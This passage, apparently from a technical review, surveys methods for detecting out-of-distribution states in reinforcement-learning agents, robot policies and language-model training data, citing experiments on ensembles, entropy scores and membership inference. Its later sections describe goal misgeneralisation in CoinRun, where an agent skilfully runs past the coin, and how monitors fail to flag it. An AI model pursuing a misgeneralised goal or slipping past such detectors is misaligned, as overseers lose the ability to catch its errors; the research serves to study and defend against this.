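When the difference is half as large, the bound requires four times as many tosses. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose wheels slipped in 30% of steps in training and now slip in 70%. One slip means little, but 51 steps give strong evidence that the floor has changed. Cumulative-sum tests, which add up the evidence as it arrives, don't need a fixed number of steps.

The robot may crash before it has collected enough evidence. Successive states also resemble one another, so 51 images of a mouse standing still may provide little more evidence than one toss. And if someone picks one of the coins at random before each toss, a long record can show that a second coin is in use, but not which tosses came from it.

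A longer sequence helps only if the observations differ between the two cases. Even a thousand images of the blue door and the red window are equally likely whether the goal was to reach a door or something red. To find out which it was, the agent needs evidence that depends on the goal, such as a reward at the blue door or an answer from a human.

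## Can a state be compared with the training data?

A list of fingerprints can show that an identical observation occurred in training, but one altered pixel is enough to hide the match. Engineers who have the training data can instead search it for the most similar state, the *nearest neighbour*, and use the distance to it as a score:

$$d(s) = \min_i \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s_i) \rVert$$

Here $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the stored states, and $\phi$ represents a state as numbers, such as its pixel values or the activity of a network's last layer.

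In a favourable case, this one score separates all three kinds of state. Suppose $\phi$ lists what is in each cell of a 25 by 25 maze, and the distance is the number of cells that differ. A seen state has a distance of 0. If the mouse stands on a square of maze 12 that it never visited in training, the distance is 2, because the state differs from the nearest stored one only in the square the mouse occupies now and the square it occupied then. Maze 1,001 might differ from the nearest training maze in a hundred cells, and random noise would differ from its nearest training maze in more than 250. Engineers could then treat 0 as seen, anything above 0 and up to 150 as unseen but in distribution, and anything higher as OOD.

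To find the upper threshold, they should remove one whole maze at a time from the store and measure how far its states are from the rest. If they removed only single steps, the steps just before and after would remain in the store. The distances would then be tiny, and the threshold would be so low that every new maze would raise an alarm.

The distance measures how much has changed, which can differ greatly from how much the change matters. The maze with one extra wall that seals off the cheese has a distance of only 1, so it looks more familiar than maze 1,001. With raw pixels, a slight camera shift can change thousands of values without changing the task. A better $\phi$ would help, but someone has to design or train it.

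### A policy that replays its demonstrations

Some policies may already work much like a nearest-neighbour search. Diffusion policies, which learn by copying human demonstrations, start with random numbers and remove noise in steps until a sequence of robot movements remains. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time and an empty square in the middle of the workspace.

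In the tests, the researchers put the cup between training positions, moved it slowly across the empty square or out of the fixed camera's view, and added unfamiliar objects. They also replaced the fixed camera's image with pictures of a cat and a dog. A policy that generalised should have blended the movements from nearby demonstrations and behaved erratically when given a picture of a cat.

They compared the robot's movement $\tau$ with the closest demonstration $\tau_1$ and the second closest $\tau_2$:

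$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau, \tau_1)}{s(\tau_1, \tau_2)}$$

Here $s$ is the average distance between matching points. An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5. If the demonstrations are 10 centimetres apart and the robot stays within 2 millimetres of one of them, the score is at least 0.98.

The scores stayed close to 1, with and without distractors. When the cup stood between training positions, the robot followed the demonstration for one of the four neighbouring positions. When it received a picture of a cat or a dog, it still replayed a demonstration, and in unfamiliar scenes it tended to replay the same one or two. A detector that checks only whether the robot's movements look normal would therefore not flag the cat or dog pictures.

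He and colleagues then built a policy with an explicit lookup table. They trained a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same observation and different descriptions to different observations. The policy finds the stored description most similar to the current one and replays the movement stored with it. If the similarity is below a threshold, it reports an OOD state and switches to a fallback. This policy matched the diffusion policy's 100% success rate in the training positions and took 0.009 seconds per decision instead of 2.65. A nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels completed only 63.3% of those runs.

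The similarity threshold determined whether the lookup table could use its stored demonstrations. He and colleagues tested seven altered scenes with the cup in a training position. With a threshold of 0.9, one version flagged all seven. With a threshold of 0.75, it flagged two and retrieved the right demonstration for the other five. The stricter threshold would have stopped the robot in five scenes it could probably handle.

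It is unclear how far this result extends. The robot learned from very little data, and by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. In a toy experiment by He and colleagues, a large network trained on 20 points from a star-shaped outline could only reproduce those points, but with 100,000 it learned the whole outline. Replay also can't explain why Cobbe and colleagues' agents solved 99% of new mazes after training on 128,000 mazes, since a new maze usually needs a new route.

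### Traces of training in a policy's behaviour

A company that buys a policy without its training data can't search the data for a state, but it can try *membership inference*, which means inferring from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. Networks tend to fit the items they trained on better than similar new ones, so an unusually good fit is evidence that an item was seen. Researchers mostly study membership inference as a threat to privacy, because it could reveal, for example, that a robot's developer used recordings from someone's home.

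*Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) tested policies that had learned from recorded runs to make simulated robots hop, run and walk. The researchers trained similar policies on known data, then trained a classifier to compare a candidate run with the actions of a trained policy from the same starting state. The classifier recognised single training runs with over 84% accuracy and groups of runs with over 97%. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the steps during the classifier's training, so the order of the actions provided much of the evidence.

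*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether seen states can be told apart from unseen in-distribution ones. It studies robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Peng, Li and colleagues trained two such models, OpenVLA and π0-fast, on half of the demonstrations in each of four sets of simulated tasks and held back the other half. Both halves came from the same source, so a detector could not tell them apart just from a change of scene.

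If $\hat a$ is the model's action and $a$ the demonstrated one, their simplest score is

$$-\lVert \hat a - a \rVert_1$$

A score near zero suggests that the model trained on the step. The score's average AUROC was 0.92 for OpenVLA and 0.97 for π0-fast. A similar score based on squared errors identified 71% of OpenVLA's training steps at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If these policies partly replay their demonstrations, as He and colleagues' policies did, that would help explain the results, because a replayed action matches the demonstration it came from better than it matches a new one.

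A deployed robot can't use this score, because nobody has demonstrated the right action for the state it is in. Peng and colleagues also tried using the model's confidence in its own action, which needs no demonstration. The average AUROC was 0.84 for OpenVLA and about 0.68 for π0-fast. When they replaced the original instruction with a generic question about what the robot should do, the AUROC fell to chance or slightly above.

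Whole demonstrations were much easier to recognise. Peng and colleagues fed each model the images from a demonstration and measured how smoothly the model's actions changed from one step to the next. For OpenVLA, the AUROC was above 0.99. This method is useful for auditing which recordings a developer used, but less useful during operation, because a robot will almost never repeat an entire training demonstration, even if it passes through many familiar states.

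### Test problems in a language model's training

The same question arises for language models when researchers want to know whether a model solved a test problem by reasoning or had already trained on it. The presence of test problems in training data is called *contamination*. Researchers increasingly look for it in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem several times and a program rewards the attempts with the correct answer.

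Older methods measure the probability a model assigns to a text, often through *perplexity*, which is low when the text is predictable. This suits training that makes the model reproduce given texts. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so there may be no fixed text whose probability training has raised. Reinforcement learning does tend to narrow a model's reasoning to a few paths that earned rewards. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this narrowing instead, expecting it to be stronger for problems the model had trained on.

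The Self-Critique method prompts a model to solve a problem and then solve it again in a different way. At each word or part of a word, the method records how uncertain the model is about what to write next. If the pattern of uncertainty is nearly the same in both answers, the model has probably repeated its first approach, and the method flags the problem as seen in training.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, look for narrowing in the text of a model's answers. Their method, Min-kNN Distance, samples many answers to a problem and counts the edits needed to turn each one into the answer most similar to it. It then averages the smallest of these distances. In one experiment, the answers to 45% of training problems fell into at most two clusters of similar reasoning, compared with 22% for unseen problems.

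In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) instead examine the network's internal activity. They remove key information from a problem and, separately, reword it. They hypothesise that the activity for a memorised problem changes unusually strongly when the information is removed and unusually little when only the wording changes.

The table shows the AUROC for telling training problems from other problems. Each figure for Tao and colleagues is an average over four sets of problems.

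| Method | Tao and colleagues, two models | Zhang and colleagues, average of eight models | Gwak and colleagues, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.68, 0.73, 0.49 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70, 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.44, 0.42 |
| Min-kNN Distance | not tested | 0.70 | not tested |
| LaRA | not tested | not tested | 0.63, 0.80, 0.54 |

Self-Critique did well in its inventors' tests but was close to chance in Zhang and colleagues' tests and on two of Gwak and colleagues' models. Some of this variation is probably noise, because Gwak and colleagues used 30 seen and 30 unseen problems per model, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.06 to 0.08.

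Their unseen problems also came from a 2026 mathematics competition, while the seen ones came from each model's training set, so a detector could pick up differences between the two collections. Zhang and colleagues' tests on four publicly released models have a similar weakness. They also tested four models for which researchers had controlled which problems went into training. Min-kNN Distance had an average AUROC of 0.68 on those models, so most of its success doesn't seem to depend on such differences.

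An auditor who also has the model from before reinforcement learning can better tell whether a problem was used in that training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares how often the two versions of the model solve a problem and how much their answers differ. This gave an AUROC of about 0.8 in mathematics, but it worked less well on problems the original model could already solve.

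The training algorithm explains why. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the reward $r_i$ of attempt $i$ determines its *advantage*, which says how strongly to reinforce it:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training changes the model. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the problem has almost no effect on the model even though it was in the training data. A lookup in the stored data would still find the problem, but membership inference would have hardly anything to detect.

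### Four scores for distance

Engineers often judge whether an unseen state is near the training data by using a smaller model of that data instead of searching all of it. Four common scores do this in different ways.

| Score | What engineers fit or train | What they score in a new state |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | The average and spread of a network's features | The distance from the average, relative to the spread |
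| Autoencoder error | A network that compresses training states and rebuilds them | The difference between the state and its rebuilt version |
| Random network distillation | A network that imitates a fixed random network on the training states | The difference between the two networks' outputs |
| Diffusion reconstruction error | A network that removes artificial noise from training states | The difference between the state and its version after adding and removing noise |

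*Mahalanobis distance.* If $\mu$ is the average of the features and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how they vary together, then

$$d_M(s) = \sqrt{(\phi(s)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(s)-\mu)}$$

Suppose a robot's speed in training averages 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its tilt averages 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 5. A speed of 1.3 is three standard deviations from the average, but a tilt of 5 degrees is only one. The formula also detects unusual combinations, such as a high speed with a low motor current when the two normally rise together.

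Measuring a state's distance from the average of the training data can miss gaps in that data. If a robot drove at about 1 metre per second half the time and about 3 the other half, a speed of 2 would be new, but its distance would be 0 because it equals the average. Image classifiers often reduce this problem by using a separate average for each class of image. For a policy, engineers could use a separate average for each action, although states that call for the same action may still fall into several clusters.

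*Autoencoder error.* An autoencoder compresses its training data by learning the regularities in it, so its reconstruction error should be high for states that break them. But a state can follow the regularities and still be far from the data. Suppose two sensor readings were always equal in training and lay between 0 and 1. A simple autoencoder can store the pair as one number and reconstruct both readings from it. It may then reconstruct (100, 100) perfectly but have an error of 0.14 on (0.6, 0.4), which is much closer to the data.

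Averaging the error over an image can also hide errors on small objects. In a picture of a 25 by 25 maze, the cheese takes up about 7 of 4,096 pixels. Leaving the cheese out of the reconstruction barely raises an autoencoder's average error, so that error may not reveal when the cheese is missing from the maze.

*Random network distillation.* Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced this method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) to reward agents for visiting new states. One network $f$ has random weights that never change. A second network $\hat f$ learns to predict its output on the states the agent visits, and the score is

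$$e(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The random network's output has no useful meaning, but it is always the same for the same state. The second network only has to learn that output for the mouse's current square, so its error falls with each visit, even in the icy corridor, where the next square remains uncertain. This avoids the false alarms that a detector based on unpredictability raises there.

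The score depends on the second network failing to generalise. If it learned to imitate the first network everywhere, no state would look new. This doesn't usually happen in practice, but nothing guarantees that the error will rise where engineers need it to. Because the score uses only the current state, it can't detect a change in friction that isn't visible in that state.

*Diffusion reconstruction error.* Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use this score in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. They train one network to remove noise from states and another to remove noise from actions, given the state. To score a state $s_0$, they add noise of size $\sigma$ and have the network $g$ recover the original in one step:

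$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \lVert s_0 - g(s_0 + \sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma) \rVert_2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random sample from a standard bell curve. The network pulls its input towards the training data, so a state far from the data should end up in the wrong place.

How well this works depends on the amount of noise. Suppose a state is a single number that follows a bell curve in training, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With noise of $\sigma = 1$, the best possible network has an average error of 0.4 for the ordinary state 0 and 2.5 for the extreme state 5. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the errors are almost equal, at 0.08 and 0.09, because there is so little noise to remove that the network hardly changes either state.

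Too much noise causes a different failure. If the training states are −5 and 5, equally often, and $\sigma = 100$, the network can't recover the original state from the noisy one, so it always outputs a value near 0. The average error is then 0.2 for the state 0, which never occurred in training, and 5 for the training state 5. Wang and colleagues therefore vary the amount of noise instead of keeping it constant.

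They also use the score to separate good unfamiliar actions from bad ones. A model predicts the state that would follow an OOD action. Training encourages the action if that state is in distribution and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state after the best familiar action. Otherwise, training penalises the action. For example, a mouse that has always turned left at a junction might learn to turn right if that leads to a familiar square nearer the cheese. This comes close to separating what an agent can handle from what it can't, but it depends on the prediction and value estimate being correct.

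Wang and colleagues set their threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. At the 99th percentile, 1% of training states would raise an alarm. The alarm rate on new mazes from the same generator could be much higher, since the network has fitted the training states closely. Engineers need to check the threshold for any score on levels kept out of training.

### Density is not novelty

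A more direct approach is to estimate the probability density of the training source and flag states where it is low. Even with a perfect estimate, this has a basic problem. Suppose a sensor reading $x$ between 0 and 1 has the density $p(x) = 2x$. The density is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.4 at $x = 0.2$, so 0.2 looks more unusual. Now suppose that another sensor reports $y = x^4$, which contains exactly the same information. Its density is

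$$p(y) = \frac{p(x)}{|dy/dx|} = \frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}$$

This is 0.62 for the state with $x = 0.9$ and 12.5 for the state with $x = 0.2$. The order has reversed, although the states and their source are the same. With a threshold of 1, the first sensor would flag only the state with $x = 0.2$, and the second sensor would flag only the state with $x = 0.9$.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) made this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. It also affects any definition of OOD states that uses a density threshold, including $\Omega(x) < \epsilon$. Such a definition is incomplete until someone chooses how to measure the state. The problem doesn't arise for a finite list of mazes, because each maze has the same probability under any encoding.

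Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a detector should compare two sources instead. If a share $\alpha$ of states is OOD, then

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{in distribution} \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If OOD readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio is 0.56 at $x = 0.9$ and 2.5 at $x = 0.2$ with either sensor. But calculating the ratio requires $p_{\text{out}}$, which engineers usually don't know.

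A better density model can even make a worse detector. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, ordinary data follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly centers the ordinary data far to the left flags the highest values first, which raises the AUROC to 0.92 because the OOD data happen to lie on the right.

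Density estimates are also imperfect in practice. Networks that learn the density of images sometimes assign higher densities to images from an unrelated collection than to images from the same source as their training data. One explanation is that a region of high density can contain almost no probability. If 12,288 pixel values independently follow a standard bell curve, the densest point is where all the values are 0, but nearly every sample lies about 111 units from it. A detector that flags only low-density points would never flag the point at the centre, even though samples almost never fall near it.

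In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that errors in the learned densities are a more plausible explanation. They show that even small errors can make detection fail. They also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which OOD sources matter.

### When the features overlap

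Li and colleagues mainly criticise using an image classifier's own features or uncertainty to detect OOD images. They argue that training teaches a classifier to tell its classes apart but doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

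To test how well the features distinguished ordinary from OOD images, the researchers trained another classifier on examples of both. A real detector doesn't have this advantage, because engineers don't know in advance which OOD images will turn up. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate the two kinds on difficult image collections. Its error was still over 5% with features from the largest network, which had trained on images from across the internet.

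Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That is somewhat too strong, because their test classifier was linear and a more flexible one might separate more of the images.

They also found that Mahalanobis distance can work poorly even when the features contain the necessary information, because it uses all of them, including many that are irrelevant to the difference at hand. When they used OOD examples to choose the most relevant combinations of features, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose one set for all OOD data.

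Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### From classifiers to policies

The argument about features applies to policies too. If a network only has to choose between up, down, left and right, training puts little pressure on it to represent anything that never affected that choice. Suppose a real cat sits in one of the mouse's corridors. If the network's features represent only walls, the mouse and the cheese, they may hardly change, and the mouse will walk into the cat. Witty and colleagues warned of the same problem when they measured feature distances in Amidar.

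The error rates don't carry over so easily to policies. A classifier that knows only cats and trucks can't label a dog correctly, but a policy may act well in a state from outside its training source. If two states have the same features because the difference between them is irrelevant, the policy should treat them alike, and failing to flag the unfamiliar one does no harm. Li and colleagues also judged single inputs, whereas a policy produces a sequence of states, so weak evidence from each can add up.

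They found that the reconstruction loss of a modern image diffusion model failed badly as an OOD score, so Wang and colleagues' method may be less reliable for policies that use camera images than for those that use short lists of joint angles and speeds.

A detector can be useful without separating the two sources perfectly, which is the best reply to Li and colleagues. In the earlier run of 100,000 states, 100 were OOD, and the detector caught 95 of them but raised about 5,000 false alarms. A second detector that caught only half of the OOD states but had a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would raise 50 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. If each alarm blocks a junction, engineers may well prefer the second detector, even though it misses more OOD states.

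Engineers can also often name the changes that worry them most, such as daylight, a dirty lens or a person inside the fence in a factory, and train a detector on examples of them. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the detector will then recognise similar cases but may miss very different ones. It is safer to use a separate network for this, because when Li and colleagues trained an image classifier itself to be uncertain about OOD examples, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

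## Does the policy know when it is lost?

Most of the detectors described so far compare a state with the training data or with a separate model of that data. Others compute a score from the networks the agent uses to act, or from several copies of them. Epistemic uncertainty tends to be higher where training data are sparse, so a very uncertain value estimate or choice of action should indicate an unfamiliar state.

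### Five estimates of one state

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn the same task, either from different samples of the data or just from different random starting weights. The usual score is the variance of their estimates:

$$\sigma^2(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat v_k(s) - \bar v(s)\big)^2$$

Here $\hat v_k$ is the value estimate of network $k$, and $\bar v$ is the average of all $K$ estimates. Suppose five networks each estimate the value of three states for the mouse, which gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

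| State | Five estimates | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move from the cheese in a training maze | 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9, 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| Noise over the camera image | 4, 15, 9, 12, 10 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| An empty corner where the cheese always was in training | 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.0, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.004 |

The average is the same in every row, so it can't separate the states. The variance easily distinguishes the noisy image. It stays low in the icy corridor because all five networks learn the same average over the slips.

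The variance doesn't detect the error in the empty corner. The true value is 0 if the mouse waits there until time runs out, but the five networks agree more closely there than in the training maze. Variance measures disagreement, so it can't reveal an error that all the networks share.

### Cheaper ways to get several answers

Training many complete networks takes a lot of computation, so UBOOD, the method that Sedlmeier and colleagues tested on their shifted grids, uses one network whose last layer is split into ten "heads", each producing its own estimate. In one version, each head receives each piece of training data with a probability of 0.7, so the heads learn from different samples. Another version adds the output of a fixed random network to the heads' estimates. The heads learn to compensate for this addition where there are data, but not necessarily elsewhere.

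*Dropout at run time* is another way to get several estimates from one network. The detector switches off a random selection of neurons, runs the state through the network and records the estimate. It repeats this 40 or 80 times with different selections and calculates the variance of the estimates.

In UBOOD, the ensembles were more uncertain on the most altered grid than on the training grid, and the gap grew during training. Dropout showed no such difference. The ensembles' uncertainty also rose as the agent's return fell, whereas dropout's uncertainty fell sharply between two of the altered grids even though the return fell too. Sedlmeier and colleagues point to an explanation from image classification, where dropout reduces the network's capacity and its repeated predictions vary too little. The ensembles' success is weaker evidence about competence than it looks, because each shift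 made the grid both less familiar and harder for the agent.

In 2021, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro compared ensembles, dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of neurons. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum and playing the video game Pong. They concluded that ensembles worked best overall, but their main results list the best of several trials, and the averages over five trials are less impressive.

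| Task and change | Method | Best AUROC | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole four times as long | Ensemble | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| CartPole, pole four times as long | DropConnect | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| CartPole, a quarter of the force | Dropout | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Pendulum, pole a tenth as long | Ensemble | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Pendulum, pole five times as heavy | Dropout | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The ensemble did poorly on the pendulum, which used a different learning algorithm from the other two tasks. The benchmark included only altered tasks in which the trained policy failed, so a detector could score well and still raise constant false alarms in altered tasks that the policy can handle.

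### Uncertainty about what to do

PPO policies give each action a probability, so engineers can also measure how undecided the policy is. The *entropy* of the action probabilities is

$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy of the mouse's policy is 0.17 if it gives one direction a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, and 1.39 if all four are equally likely. Sedlmeier et al. proposed using this entropy as a score, which they called PEOC. They reasoned that a good policy usually doesn't act at random, so training should lower the entropy in the states it covers.

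They trained each policy on four levels of CoinRun and kept the eight of 40 that reached the maximum return. Their "out-of-distribution" states came from new levels made by the same generator. This report classes those states as unseen but in-distribution, so the experiment tested whether entropy can distinguish seen states from unseen ones.

The fully trained policies could only weakly tell new levels from the four they were trained on. Their median AUROC was 0.63, slightly below an autoencoder's 0.65. The same policies had reached 0.74 after their first training update, when they could barely have learned to play. This fits the theory poorly, because the gap between seen and new levels should have grown as the policies became more decisive in the levels they were trained on. Sedlmeier et al. suggest that the networks start with general features of the image and later concentrate on those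 that help the policy act.

Entropy also has a problem that more training won't solve. If two corridors lead to the cheese by equally short routes, a perfect policy can choose either, so its entropy may be 0.69 even in a maze it has visited a thousand times. In a new maze that the policy generalises to, the entropy may be close to 0. Entropy would then be a poor test of novelty but a useful sign of what the policy can handle. Sedlmeier et al. left open how the score behaves when a policy generalises successfully.

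### Training networks to disagree

Ordinary ensembles depend on chance differences between networks. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) introduces UARL, a method that encourages these differences through training. UARL uses an ensemble of *critics*, networks that estimate the value of taking an action in a state. The critics learn from recordings of a normal simulator and of one with a changed property, such as a heavier robot.

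Let $Q_i$ be a critic's estimate and $y_i$ its learning target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Training minimises

$$\underbrace{(Q_i - y_i)^2}_{\text{normal recordings}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\exp\!\left(-\frac{(Q_i - y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)}_{\text{changed recordings}}$$

averaged over each set of recordings. The first term makes the critics accurate in normal conditions. The second penalises them for being accurate in changed ones. With the researchers' choice of $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty is 1 if the estimate equals the target, 0.14 if it misses by 0.02, and almost nothing if it misses by 0.05. This term doesn't compare the critics with one another, so they disagree only if they miss their targets in different ways.

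Danesh and colleagues use the critics to decide whether a policy is ready for use outside the simulator. They collect a few recordings from the place where the robot will work, using a controller they already consider safe, and measure the critics' variance on them. If the variance is above a threshold, they treat the changed recordings as normal, change the simulator further and continue training. They deploy the policy once the variance falls below the threshold.

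This test was tried on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The first policy was trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body. It walked stably in simulation, but the critics' variance on ten recordings from the real robot was too high to pass. After further training with changes of up to 3 kg, the variance was low enough. The new policy then carried a 3 kg load over concrete, carpet and terrazzo in 60-second trials without failing. These trials are not evidence that the rejected policy would have failed.

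In simulation, the critics separated familiar body masses from unfamiliar ones more consistently than four other uncertainty-based methods. As training continued, their variance on the target recordings fell and the policy's return rose. The method needs recordings from the target environment, and it changes only one property at a time. Critics trained to disagree about mass may well give similar estimates when they meet a danger that was never simulated, and so fail to flag it.

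### Lava in unseen levels

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tests whether uncertainty predicts failure among unseen in-distribution states, which few experiments do. This comes closer to measuring what a policy can handle. Every test level was new but came from the same source as the training levels, so an alarm that responded only to new levels would have gone off on all of them and been useless.

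The first experiments used 5 by 5 grids, each with a goal and one cell of lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for entering the lava, and either event ended the episode. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, while entering the lava counted as a catastrophe. Even after training on 1,000 grids, a standard DQN agent sometimes walked into the lava in new ones.

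Two changes made this less common. The first was averaging the action values of nine separately trained networks. In one new grid, a single network gave its highest value to the move into the lava, but the average was highest for a safe move. The second was adding a danger classifier, trained on the agent's past moves and whether each had ended in lava. Before each move, the classifier checked the agent's actions in order of preference until it found one that was safe enough. If none was, the episode ended.

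When trained on more than 100 grids, agents that used the classifier reached the goal in fewer new grids than agents without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

OATML, the Oxford group behind the study, then used a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. It trained five PPO agents on each of four sets, with 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices, by vote or by averaging, did not significantly reduce deaths in new levels. In a blog post, OATML suggests that combining agents can make successive actions inconsistent, which matters little in a grid but can ruin a jump because jumping depends on momentum.

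Kenton and colleagues therefore tried using the ensemble to call a human instead. If $\mu$ is the average of the five agents' value estimates and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the score is

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. They ran the agents on 1,000 new levels and checked how well the score predicted a fall into lava within a set number of steps. For agents with 10 training levels, including $\sigma$ improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less when they tried to predict ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels.

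The time limit is a serious problem because the agent can't change where it lands once it has jumped, and a jump can take about five steps to end in lava. A warning one step before the lava is therefore too late to act on. Ten steps before, the agent may not have jumped yet, so whether it ends up in lava depends on actions it hasn't chosen. A useful alarm has to go off before the jump, when the networks' disagreement is less informative. The weaker results with more training levels may mean that the networks had come to make some of the same mistakes.

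### Running past the coin

Kenton and colleagues' agents died because they misjudged their jumps. Goal misgeneralisation is a different kind of failure, in which an agent moves skilfully towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it in the full version of CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

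The agent's value estimate did not reveal its mistake. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, as with the empty corner in the earlier example. Since agents from separate training runs made the same mistake, an ensemble of them would probably agree that the end of the level was valuable.

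The value estimate did not match the policy's behavior. When the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept running right in all 114 cases, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall.

They also tried to distinguish a lost agent from one with the wrong goal, using a small grid. They calculated whether a path was more likely to come from an agent heading for some goal square or from a fixed set of responses. A policy that had memorised a route and then got stuck had a 7% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 99.99% both for a policy that went to the goal's old position and for one that went to the correct position. The measure can therefore show that an agent is competent, but someone still has to know the intended goal to judge whether it succeeded.

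More varied training largely fixes the failure. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect them anywhere in the level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes ACE, an agent that continues learning in the new levels without receiving rewards. In one example, it goes back for a coin where a standard agent stays stuck. Each remedy gives the agent experience of levels where the coin and the end are in different places, which engineers can provide only if they suspect that the difference matters.

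### Asking for help at the wrong moment

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could ask for help. They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step.

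Five scores based on the agent's action probabilities, including entropy, all improved the results, but the agent mostly asked for help when it reached the wall at the far right and rarely when it came to the coin. Asking at the wall was correct in a sense, because the agent had never been there without a coin, but by then it had already run past the coin.

Next they used Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. It did only slightly better than the action scores when applied to the raw images. It did better when applied to the activity of the policy's second-to-last layer, but the requests still showed no connection to the coin's appearance.

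Asking the expert for help at random beat all the action-based scores and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert can often intervene before the agent passes the coin. An uncertainty score has to beat this baseline before engineers can conclude that it detects anything useful.

To find out how much better a detector could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when to call the expert. They trained both on the test levels, which engineers wouldn't normally have. Both networks did far better than the other methods, but they learned different strategies.

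| What the network receives | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The policy's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

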